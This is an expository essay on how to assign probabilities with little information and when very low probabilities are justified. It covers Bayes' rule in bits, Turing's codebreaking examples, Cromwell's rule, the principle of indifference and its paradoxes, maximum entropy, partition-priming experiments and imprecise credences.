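# Assigning probabilities with little information, and when a very low probability is justified

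## What a probability says and what can make it low

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. Some probabilities describe frequencies, such as the share of men who live to seventy. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and in much of statistics, a probability can also describe how strongly a person believes a claim. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences don't require a repeatable experiment, so people can have them about whether a particular defendant is guilty or whether there is life on a planet nobody has visited.

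The right probability depends on what a person knows, so two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. Alan Turing gives an example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper on codebreaking that stayed secret for decades. If 20% of men live to seventy, someone who knows only that Hitler is a man should give him a 0.2 chance of reaching that age. Someone who also knows that Hitler is 52 should say about 0.5, because about half of men that age live to seventy. In *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, describes a coin that is certainly biased, though nobody knows which way. A probability of 0.5 for heads is still reasonable, even though 0.5 is the one long-run frequency the coin cannot have. Heads would also get 0.5 if the coin had been tossed ten thousand times and found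 fair, so the number alone does not show which of the two coins it describes.

This raises two questions that become pressing when a probability is very low. What must someone know before they are justified in assigning any probability? And how does a very low probability based on information differ from one that reflects only how sure someone feels? Answering both first requires a little arithmetic.

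### Bayes' rule

The prior is the probability of a claim before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, most simply in terms of odds. A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

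The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In Turing's example, which uses figures he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two thirds of the men who die of heart failure die in their beds, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. Suppose a man died in his bed. The likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the posterior odds are 2 to 3. The probability that he died of heart failure has risen from 20% to 40%.

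Suppose also that the man's father died of heart failure (a likelihood ratio of 2.4, on Turing's figures) and that the man slept on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). The three ratios multiply to 64, and the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Multiplying them assumes, as Turing stated, that the three facts are independent of one another both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. That assumption could easily be false here. A man too ill to climb stairs, whatever his illness, is more likely both to sleep on the ground floor and to die in bed, so multiplying those two ratios would count some of the same information twice.

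### Bits of evidence

Codebreakers had to multiply thousands of such ratios, so they took logarithms and added instead. I. J. Good, a statistician who had been Turing's assistant in 1941, recalled in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing named the units. A factor of ten was a ban, and a tenth of a ban was a deciban. The name came from Banbury, the town where the scoring sheets were printed. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive.

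The bit is a more familiar unit today. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds of a claim, and it equals about three decibans. Turing's three clues have a combined ratio of 64, so together they are worth six bits. The prior odds of 1 to 4 were two bits below even, so the clues bring the heart-failure theory to four bits above even, or 16 to 1.

Each bit of evidence against a claim halves its odds. Twenty halvings turn even odds into 1 to 1,048,576, so a claim that starts at fifty-fifty needs about 20 bits against it to reach one in a million, and about 30 to reach one in a billion. Each bit in favour doubles the odds, so 20 bits bring a one-in-a-million claim back to about even odds, and 20 more leave about one chance in a million that it is false.

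These distances are hard to see in percentages. Going from 11% to 10% and going from 1% to one in a million both look like a drop of about one percentage point. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online reference work on mathematics, puts the first at about 0.15 bits and the second at about 13.3. Someone who revises "about 1%" to "one in a million" is implicitly claiming to have as much evidence as it would take to lower a probability from 50% to one in ten thousand.

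### Starting low and being driven low

A claim can have a very low probability from the start, because it is one narrow possibility among many, or end up with one because of the evidence against it.

A claim can have a low probability simply because it has many alternatives. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007), Yudkowsky considers a lottery that draws six balls from seventy, which allows 131,115,985 combinations. Nobody has evidence against any particular ticket, but each starts about 27 bits below even odds because it shares the total probability equally with all the others. Yudkowsky then imagines a box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep is worth two bits. If fourteen independent boxes all beep, the odds rise to about 2 to 1 in favour of the ticket, and if seventeen do, they rise to about 128 to 1. Ten boxes are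 far too few, because even though a losing combination would pass all ten only about once in a million tries, more than a hundred of the 131 million would pass on average.

Outside lotteries, somebody has to build the list of possibilities, and some parts of it will be better grounded than others. Turing imagined three messages of an unfamiliar kind, each with V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and asked how probable it was that the cipher had a rule fixing those letters. He put the chance of a rule of this general type at 1 in 500, "a complete guess", and the chance that it concerned those two places at 1 in 15, a somewhat better grounded guess. He put the chance that the fixed pair was VG at 1 in 676, because there are 26 × 26 pairs and he saw nothing special about this one. Multiplying these gives the rule a probability of about 1 in 5,000,000, or 22 bits below even odds, before the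 messages are counted as evidence. Without a rule, all three messages would show VG in those places only about once in 309 million (676³) cases, so the messages raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

The 676 comes from counting and the 500 only from a codebreaker's feel for ciphers, yet both enter the product in the same way. If Turing had guessed 1 in 5,000 instead, the final odds would have been about 6 to 1. He also called the whole argument "to some extent fallacious", because it compared the rule only with pure chance and left out other explanations, including ones nobody had yet thought of.

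The same paper also has an example of evidence lowering a probability, from the Vigenère cipher, in which the sender shifts every letter in a given column along the alphabet by the same secret amount. There are 26 possible shifts, so each starts at odds of 1 to 25. Turing tried one of them on a column of nine letters and got C, Q, W, three S's, O, A and V. The S's count in favour of that shift, because S is common in English. But Q appears only about twice in a thousand letters, so it cuts the odds by a factor of 20. Together, the nine letters cut the odds by a factor of about 7, leaving the shift with a probability of roughly 1 in 180. That is not yet very low, but every further letter adds evidence, and Turing expected the full traffic to make the right key almost certain and the others "virtually impossible".

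Many claims have a low probability partly because they started with one and partly because evidence counted against them. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, in *Phil/Stat/Law* (2013), asked whether the presumption of innocence means that jurors should begin with a very small probability of guilt, no more than 1/N, where N is the size of some population. In a city of a million people, the probability of guilt would then start 20 bits below even odds, before any testimony. The prosecution would need about 27 bits of evidence to bring the jury to 99%, and a good alibi would lower the already low probability further.

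The way to check a probability of one in a hundred million depends on why it is so low. For a lottery ticket, we check whether the list of possibilities is right and whether the claim really covers such a small part of it. For a failed hypothesis, we check what the evidence was, how strong it was, and whether its pieces were independent. Someone who says "one in a billion" without such a list, thirty bits of evidence, or a theory that would supply either has given no reason to treat the number as more than a feeling.

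### Why zero is excluded

Schachtman's question arose from a class in which he had said that prior probabilities of 0 and 1 were not allowed. A juror who starts at exactly zero cannot convict, whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed adding a ban on priors of 0 and 1 to the axioms of probability in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). He suggested calling it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. A prior of 1 has the same defect as a prior of 0. Tommaso Costa's *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) attributes to Karl Popper the argument that a hypothesis with probability 1 makes learning impossible. Lindley exempted matters of logic, so once an accurate calculation has settled the millionth digit of π, the other nine candidates may be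 given probability zero.

People can also assign a probability of zero without stating it. Lindley imagined a scientist who models a string of ones and zeros as tosses of a coin whose chance is exactly ½. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives a probability of ½ to the next digit being a one, because the model gave zero probability to any other bias. Allowing every bias fixes this, but the scientist will still give a one a probability of about ½ after a strictly alternating string, where almost anyone else would see the pattern. Lindley still accepted working with a simple model that has a probability near 1, as long as people are prepared to abandon it when unexpected data arrive.

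Yudkowsky points out in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) that zero is infinitely far down on a scale of bits. So, according to Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, nobody who starts out less than certain can reach certainty through a finite number of ordinary observations. One in a billion is only 30 bits down. Forty bits of evidence in favour would raise a claim from one in a billion to better than 1,000 to 1 on, but would not move a claim at zero. Cromwell's rule is therefore no objection to 10⁻⁹ or any smaller positive probability, nor does it help in choosing between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³.

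Philosophers dispute how widely the rule applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1. This person gives zero credence to the claim that the bias is exactly 0.5, since a single point has no width, yet their beliefs don't seem incoherent. Some defenders of the rule respond by using infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Lindley's version avoids the problem because he required non-zero probabilities only for quantities with finitely many possible values. For continuous quantities, he required the density to be non-zero everywhere. The claims in most practical disputes, such as whether a defendant committed a crime, have finitely many possible values.

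### Whether coherence is enough

None of this settles where a prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians, among them the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, hold that any prior is permissible if it is coherent, which means at least that a person's credences together obey the rules of probability. The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so this person spends $105 to receive $100. Subjective Bayesians impose nothing beyond such requirements, so on their view a person doesn't need to know anything in particular before a probability is permissible.

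In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey thought it "a meaningless question" which initial degrees of belief are justified. He expected that a person's opinions could be traced back to priors shaped by natural selection, with some preference for simpler alternatives, but he could not see what it would mean to call those priors logically justified. Lindley also held a subjective view, and doubted that we are ever without information: "as long as the words mean something to us, we know something."

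The standard complaint is that this permits too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some coherent priors never generalise from experience, so a person could see any number of black ravens and be no more confident that the next one will be black. Objective Bayesians want further rules to exclude such priors. Subjective Bayesians reply that shared evidence brings people's opinions closer over time, and Lindley argued that two scientists who both follow Cromwell's rule will eventually agree, given suitable data.

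That reply works well when data are plentiful. Suppose two people assign a claim probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and agree on the likelihood ratio of everything they see. Each bit of evidence shifts their log-odds by the same amount, so the 23-bit gap between them never shrinks. After 40 bits in favour, the gap hardly matters, since both are above 99.9%. But if they get only three bits in favour, one will be at 7% and the other at one in 125 million. Their disagreement then comes almost entirely from their priors, which neither is obliged to defend on the subjective view.

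Coherence can still expose some carelessly low probabilities. Lindley recommended asking people for several related probabilities and checking whether they are consistent. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of one in a billion, but also says that a certain event has a 1% chance of happening and that the claim has a 1% chance of being true if it does. The last two answers imply that the claim's probability is at least one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times the stated figure. At least one of the three numbers has to change, but coherence alone does not determine which.

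## Dividing probability equally among possibilities

The oldest rule that objective Bayesians have proposed for choosing a prior is to divide the probability equally among the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921, long after it was established. The philosopher of science John Norton (2008) states the principle in *Ignorance and Indifference* as the rule that we should believe each of several outcomes equally if we have no grounds for preferring any of them to the others. Pierre-Simon Laplace had earlier used the same idea to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally uncertain about each case. Under this definition, each face of a die has a probability of 1/6.

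### Where 1/n comes from

The physicist Edwin Jaynes treated probability theory as an extension of deductive logic, as van Elst (2018) explains in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*. Jaynes derived the equal shares from symmetry. Suppose exactly one of n possibilities is true, and we know nothing that tells them apart except their labels, A₁ to Aₙ. If somebody swaps the labels A₁ and A₂, our information doesn't change, so the probability we give to "A₁" shouldn't change either, even though the label now belongs to what used to be A₂. That can only happen if the two possibilities had equal probabilities. The same argument works for every other pair, so all n probabilities are equal. They must add up to 1, so each is 1/n.

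The derivation is sound, but it starts from a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Using it requires knowing what belongs on the list, what counts as a single item, and that the items differ only in their labels. A person who knew nothing about the subject could not make the list.

Equal probabilities can also be based on information of very different quality. Someone who examines a die knows that every fact favouring one face, such as its shape or weight, has a matching fact favouring each of the others. Someone who has only heard that an object has six possible states would also assign each a probability of 1/6, but without such knowledge. Norton distinguishes these cases and considers physical symmetry the more reliable guide. One in 131 million is a good figure for a ticket in Yudkowsky's lottery because a machine mixes the balls, and we know roughly how. If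 we had only a list of 131 million possibilities and no such mechanism, we would get the same number with much less support.

### One question, two lists

Keynes gave an example in which the principle contradicts itself. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else about him. With three possibilities, France gets 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we could also count only two possibilities, France and the British Isles. France then gets 1/2, although we have learned nothing new about the man.

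A book of unknown colour is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of 1/2 for red. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for blue and 1/2 for black, making an impossible total of 3/2. We could avoid this by dividing the probability equally among a list of colours, but then the answer depends on the list. Red gets 1/11 on a list of eleven basic colours, while on a paint manufacturer's chart its probability depends on what fraction of the shades are red.

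Dividing probability equally lets anyone lower the probability of an outcome by listing more alternatives. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. If we think of a hundred such scenarios and the aliens kill everybody in only one, equal division seems to give that outcome a probability of 1%. Adding another hundred scenarios in which they don't would cut it to 0.5%. Alexander objects that the scenarios are neither equally specific nor equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possible histories than a scenario in which their religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years.

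Several people have tried to limit the principle so that it gives only one answer. Keynes wanted to forbid applying it to two lists when one comes from merging or splitting items on the other. The philosopher Donald Gillies suggested that one of the lists may be the appropriate one, since a list of two and a list of three differ in more than their labels. The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman recommended choosing a level of detail by "scientific judgment". Norton finds it far-fetched that some feature of one list would entitle us to use that list alone. Even if there were such a feature, someone who didn't know about it would face the same contradiction.

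Kass and Wasserman's advice is sensible for a scientist who understands the problem, but the probability then depends on that understanding, which ordinary probability theory cannot supply. Swanson (2024) points out in *The Principles of Probability* that the theory cannot even rigorously express the principle of indifference, which remains a heuristic unless someone adds a richer logic, as Swanson does.

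### Wine and water

Keynes's two lists at least look different, but Norton adapts an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises in which the two descriptions are mirror images. A glass contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. How probable is it that there is no more water than wine?

For a quantity that varies continuously, applying the principle means giving equal probability to equal intervals. The ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2, a range of length 1.5. There is no more water than wine when x is between 1/2 and 1, an interval of length 0.5, so the probability is 1/3. But we could just as well use the ratio of wine to water, 1/x, which also lies between 1/2 and 2. There is no more water than wine when 1/x is between 1 and 2, an interval of length 1, so the probability is 2/3.

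Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so nothing about either could justify preferring it. The symmetry also requires the same curve to describe our beliefs about x and about 1/x. A flat curve can't do this, because it would put 1/3 of the probability below 1 for both ratios. Since 1/x is below 1 exactly when x is above 1, x would have a 1/3 chance of being below 1 and a 1/3 chance of being above it, and these chances should add up to 1. So the principle is wrong for both ratios.

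A curve that passes is a density proportional to 1/x. (The area under a density over some interval is the probability of that interval.) To make the total area 1, the constant has to be 1/ln 4. The area between 1/2 and 1 is then ln 2/ln 4, which is exactly 1/2. Norton notes that infinitely many other curves pass too. One of them comes from giving equal probability to equal intervals of water's share of the whole mixture, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3. All these curves give 1/2 to the original question, but they can disagree about others:

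| Quantity with a flat curve | No more water than wine | At least 1.5 times as much water as wine |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of water to wine | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ratio of wine to water | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Logarithm of either ratio (density proportional to 1/x) | 1/2 | about 0.21 |
| Water's share of the mixture | 1/2 | 1/5 |

### Changing the units

The statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and, later, Jaynes tried to turn this kind of symmetry into a general method. They asked which changes to a problem's description should make no difference, then looked for a prior that stays the same under those changes.

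Jaynes's example is an unknown length of time, t, which one experimenter measures in minutes and another in seconds. If both know nothing about its size, Jaynes argued, they should use the same probability density, p. Suppose the second experimenter's numbers are q times the first's. Any interval is then q times as wide on the second scale, so the density there must be q times lower to give the interval the same probability: p(qt) = p(t)/q. This must hold for every q, since the choice of units is arbitrary. Setting t = 1 gives p(q) = p(1)/q, so the density is a constant divided by t. Norton, following Jaynes, calls this the Jeffreys prior. It gives every tenfold range the same probability, so 1 to 10 seconds is as probable as 10 to 100 seconds.

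The Jeffreys prior and a flat prior can give very different probabilities. If a process takes between one second and a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), a flat prior gives a probability of about nine in a million that it takes less than ten seconds. The Jeffreys prior gives 1/6, because the interval from one to ten seconds is one of six tenfold ranges. No observation supports the lower figure over the higher one. It is lower only because the flat prior spreads probability evenly over seconds instead of over powers of ten.

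To use the Jeffreys prior, we have to know that only relative size matters for t. We also need lower and upper limits, because the area under a curve proportional to 1/t is infinite between zero and infinity, and multiplying by a constant can't make it equal 1. Moving the upper limit from a million seconds to a trillion would lower our answer from 1/6 to 1/12.

Norton also doubts that the two experimenters are in the same position. They know how their units are related, so the one using minutes knows that their number will be a sixtieth of the number in seconds. The wine and water problem has no such asymmetry. Jaynes assumes that this difference is too small to matter, which is plausible but still a judgement about the problem.

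A more serious difficulty is that greater ignorance produces more symmetries, which eventually conflict. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x with 1 − x gives a description of the same form, so by the wine-and-water reasoning x and 1 − x should have the same density. That puts half the probability below 0.5. But replacing x with 1 − √(2x − x²) also reverses the range, and doing it twice returns the original number, just as with 1 − x. This replacement leaves the point at about 0.293 unchanged, so half the probability must also lie below 0.293. The two requirements together leave no probability between 0.293 and 0.5. Norton shows that requiring invariance under all such replacements gives every interval a probability of zero, although the total must be 1.

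Jaynes acknowledged the problem in 1973, writing that in cases like wine and water so much may be unspecified that "no solution can conform" to all the invariances. In a later book he called complete initial ignorance too vague to determine a prior, and required the user to specify which operations turn the problem into an equivalent one. Norton concludes that the result is at best a "partial ignorance prior", since a person who can specify those operations already knows something. Norton holds that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance.

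### Maximum entropy

For people who have some information but not enough to settle every probability, Jaynes also championed choosing the set of probabilities with the highest entropy among all those that fit the information. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. We calculate it by multiplying each probability by its logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign. With base-2 logarithms, a die with six equally probable faces has an entropy of about 2.6 bits, and a die certain to land on six has an entropy of zero.

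If we know only that a die has six faces, the rule gives 1/6 to each, as the principle of indifference does. Now suppose we learn that the average of a great many rolls was 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have an average of 4.5, including one that gives four and five a probability of 1/2 each. The set with the highest entropy assumes as little as possible beyond the average. It makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower face, so the probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

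The maximum entropy rule still requires a list of possibilities. With no other information, France gets 1/3 if the list is France, Ireland and Great Britain, but 1/2 if the list is France and the British Isles. For continuous quantities, we also have to choose the scale on which a flat curve counts as the most spread out. For the glass, we again get 1/3 if we choose the ratio of water to wine and 2/3 if we choose the ratio of wine to water. So maximum entropy is a careful way to add partial information to a partition, but it doesn't help us choose the partition.

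### Whether an unknown statement gets 50%

The shortest useful list of possibilities is that a statement is true or that it is false. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is a question made of nonsense words, "are bloxors greeblic?" Anyone who gives another figure is relying on more than uncertainty and has to make a specific case for it. Alexander was arguing with the economist Tyler Cowen, against the idea that deep uncertainty about an outcome is a reason to think it improbable.

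The usual defence of 50% is that every statement has a negation, and if we have no idea which of the two we are looking at, any other probability would favour one of them for no reason. Defenders add that 50% is even odds, or zero bits of evidence in either direction, so it is the natural place to start counting evidence.

Critics reply that anyone evaluating a statement knows what the statement is, and that its form already gives some information about its probability. "Alice is a banker" must be at least as probable as "Alice is a feminist banker who plays the piano", whoever Alice is. More generally, the statements "P", "P and Q" and "P and not Q" cannot all have a probability of 50%, because the probabilities of the last two must add up to that of the first. Some critics would give each statement a starting probability based on its complexity.

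Defenders can accept all of this, because someone who can see that a statement joins two claims with "and" is no longer totally ignorant. If three sealed envelopes each contain a statement, each statement gets 50% before we open any of them. We then open the third and read that the other two statements are both true. If those two are independent, the third now has a probability of 25%. But we don't know that they are independent. They might be the same statement, which would make the probability 50%, or one might be the negation of the other, which would make it zero.

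That assumption of independence can produce a very low probability from almost no information. Suppose a plan will work only if twelve conditions hold, and we know nothing about any of them. Giving each condition 50% and multiplying gives the plan one chance in 4,096. If any one of the twelve were enough, the same method would give it 4,095 chances in 4,096. But if the conditions either all hold or all fail, the probability is 50% in both cases. Knowing nothing about the conditions gives us no reason to think they are independent, so it doesn't justify the low figure.

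How a question comes up can also matter. The argument from negation works if people are equally likely to ask about a statement and its negation, but they often ask whether a particular drug cures cancer and seldom ask whether it fails to. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, Alexander suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't, so recognising the word "drug" is enough reason to move away from 50%.

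Some people nevertheless apply 50% to events they understand quite well. Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes online commenters who insist that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next hundred years is 50/50 because nothing like it has happened before. Wiblin suggests asking them how probable such a war is in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and at any time in the next two hundred. He argues that they contradict themselves if they answer 50% to all three. Strictly, the answers are consistent only if war in either century would guarantee war in the other, which nobody believes. If the two centuries were independent, a 50% chance of war in each would mean a 75% chance of war at some point in the two hundred years.

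So 50% is defensible for "bloxors are greeblic", because all we know about it is that it is supposed to be a statement. When we understand a claim, we need support for assigning it 50%, just as we would for assigning it 1%.

### How lists affect people's estimates

The partition problem also shows up in the probabilities people give. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), the psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich asked about the same event in two ways. They asked some people how probable it was that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't. They asked others how probable it was that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. Dividing probability equally would give 1/2 for the first wording and 1/7 for the second.

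In one experiment, 94 people answered three such questions, about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and the stock market. When the wording suggested a full list of possibilities, 49% of the answers matched an equal share of that list, while 19% did when it suggested only two. The answer 1/2 made up 8% of answers with the list wording and 19% with the two-way wording.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether mentioning a whole class of events simply makes people give lower numbers. They asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. An equal split over the seven days gives weekdays five-sevenths, which is more than the half they get from a two-way split. The average answer was 72% with the list wording and 61% with the two-way wording, so people moved towards the equal share even when it was higher.

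The wording also mattered when people had relevant information. In another experiment, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for K.T., one of a hundred applicants for ten jobs. The letter described K.T. as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of getting an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that brought the other applicants to mind.

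These were small samples, and a much larger repetition found weaker effects. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, put all the questions to 603 Americans online, using one style of wording for half of them and the other style for the rest. They replaced the university and the company in the original questions and told people how many teams were in the lacrosse league. The median answers were:

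| Event | Equal share of the full list | Two-way wording | List wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team league | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| K.T. gets an offer | 10% | 70% | 50% |

The effect was clear for K.T. and both weather questions, and weaker for lacrosse. For IBM, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ding and Feldman also failed to reproduce Fox and Rottenstreich's experiment about choices, in which 23% of people took a bet on a stock with the two-way wording and 11% with the list wording. In the new sample, the figures were 21% and 24%.

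Most people in the new study did more than divide by the number of items. Even with the two-way wording, the median for Sunday was 24%, much closer to 1/7 than to 1/2. But the coherence checks Lindley recommended would not have exposed the influence of the wording, because the answers within each group were largely consistent even though the groups gave different probabilities for the same event. Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, and on average the two answers added up to about 100% in nine of the ten combinations of event and wording.

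Analysts often obtain probabilities from experts by giving them a complete list of events and asking for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found across five studies that people's answers were biased towards equal probabilities for the items on whatever list they received. This happened both with separate events and with continuous quantities divided into ranges. Fox and Clemen attribute the bias to people starting from equal probabilities and adjusting too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

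*Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* reports that letting people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number does not remove the bias. But when the suggested list of possibilities conflicted with the correct one, some people widened their range to include the probabilities implied by both.

If an expert gives an event a 2% probability after seeing it on a list of fifty possibilities, the estimate may partly reflect the length of the list. An analyst can check this by merging several of the other items and seeing whether a different group of experts gives the event a higher probability.

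### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "no idea"

People asked for a probability may answer "50" to express that they have no idea, rather than to give a probability. In several surveys, people estimating the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, answered exactly 50 suspiciously often. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the format of the question. When people could write any number, some used 50 for "fifty-fifty" in this sense. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

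Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, warned that answers of 50% meaning "I don't know" cause problems for analysts who take them literally. The distortion is greatest when the true probability is low. Suppose nine people in ten put an event at 1%, and the tenth says 50% because they don't know. The average is 5.9%, almost six times the estimate of everyone who had an opinion. The median stays at 1%, but it would be 50% if most of the group answered like the tenth person.

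People sometimes answer 50% because they don't know the chances, so it helps to ask them what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. An analyst can use the second answer to treat a 50% meant as an estimate differently from one given for lack of an estimate.

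## Representing ignorance without a single probability

A 50% that means "no idea" looks the same as a 50% for a fair coin. Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that no single probability can express complete ignorance. Norton represents ignorance without probabilities, while a more popular approach uses a set of probabilities instead of one.

### One value for every claim

The usual lesson of the France and wine-and-water examples is that the principle of indifference is unreliable. Norton keeps the principle but rejects the assumption that ignorance has to be represented by a probability, and uses degrees of belief that need not be numbers. We only have to be able to compare them, and a claim can never have a higher degree than something it implies. For instance, "she plays the violin well" can't have a higher degree than "she plays the violin".

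In the earlier example, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. We have no reason to favour any of the three, so each gets the same degree of belief, which Norton calls I. Suppose we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles. If we are ignorant enough, we have no reason to favour either France or the British Isles, so these two also get equal degrees. The claim that he comes from France hasn't changed, so its degree is still I, and the British Isles must also have degree I, the same as each of its parts. Probabilities can't work this way, because the British Isles would need a probability of I + I. That equals I only if I is zero, and then the probabilities of the three countries would add up to zero instead of 1.

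Norton admits that this argument is open to Gillies's objection that the two lists are not equivalent. A second argument avoids the problem by swapping claims with their negations. It uses a code with sixteen numbers, one for each logical combination of "land" and "sea". There are two code books, and each number's meaning in Book B is the negation of its meaning in Book A. We think Book A is in use, so code 6 means "sea". Then we find out that Book B is in use, so code 6 means "not sea". If we are completely ignorant, this shouldn't change how strongly we believe the content of code 6, so "sea" and "not sea" must have the same degree of belief. The same goes for every other claim that could be either true or false.

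A claim can't have a higher degree than any claim it implies. "Land and sea" implies "sea", so its degree can't be higher than that of "sea". Likewise, "not sea" implies "not both land and sea", so its degree can't be higher than that of "not both land and sea". But each claim has the same degree as its negation, so "sea" can't have a higher degree than "land and sea" either, and the two must be equal. Norton extends the argument to every claim that is neither necessarily true nor contradictory, and all of them get I. Probabilities again can't represent this, because "land", "land and sea" and "land and not sea" would each need a probability of 1/2, while the last two must add up to the first.

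The argument is weakest where it assumes that swapping a claim with its negation leaves our beliefs unchanged. "Land and sea" allows one of four combinations, and its negation allows the other three. Anyone who takes this difference as a reason to favour the negation will reject that assumption. Norton's state also has a major practical drawback, because it is "resistant to both addition and Bayesian updating". Norton thinks it is useful for reasoning about some indeterministic physical systems, but a person who starts in that state can't use Bayes' rule to reach a high or a low probability.

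### Many probabilities at once

An imprecise credence is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce defended versions of this idea. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2018) quotes Joyce's version, in which a person's opinions are whatever all the functions in the set have in common. Suppose the functions assign rain tomorrow probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6, but every function assigns snow a lower probability than rain. The person then thinks rain is more likely than snow without having an exact probability for either.

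When the person learns something, they update each function in the set separately by Bayes' rule. When they have to choose, Joyce requires them to prefer one action to another if the first has the higher expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) according to every function.

Joyce's reason for this approach is that beliefs should not be "any more definitive or unambiguous than the evidence" for them. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find that silly, and Clifton takes this to show that they already accept some imprecision and that the only question is how much. A defender of precise credences could answer that the friend has an exact credence but can't measure it to eight digits. That would explain why the answer sounds silly,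 but not what in the friend's evidence could have determined the later digits.

Sets of probabilities can also distinguish being indifferent between two options from being undecided, which a single probability cannot do. De Cooman and Miranda (2006), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, compare a coin that we know to be symmetrical with a coin that might be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed. One bet wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. With the symmetrical coin, we are indifferent between the bets. With the unknown coin, we are undecided because we have no reason to prefer either, but a single probability of 1/2 would represent us as indifferent. Adding a cent to the prize for heads shows the difference. An indifferent person should now prefer to bet on heads, but an undecided person may still have no preference, because a cent is too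 little to outweigh their uncertainty about how the coin is loaded.

*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* separately argues that overconfidence is a good objection to precise priors but doesn't straightforwardly apply to imprecise ones. It builds on a result by Gordon Belot about a class of problems that no method seems likely to get right. Someone with a precise prior must nevertheless be certain, before starting on such a problem, of getting it right.

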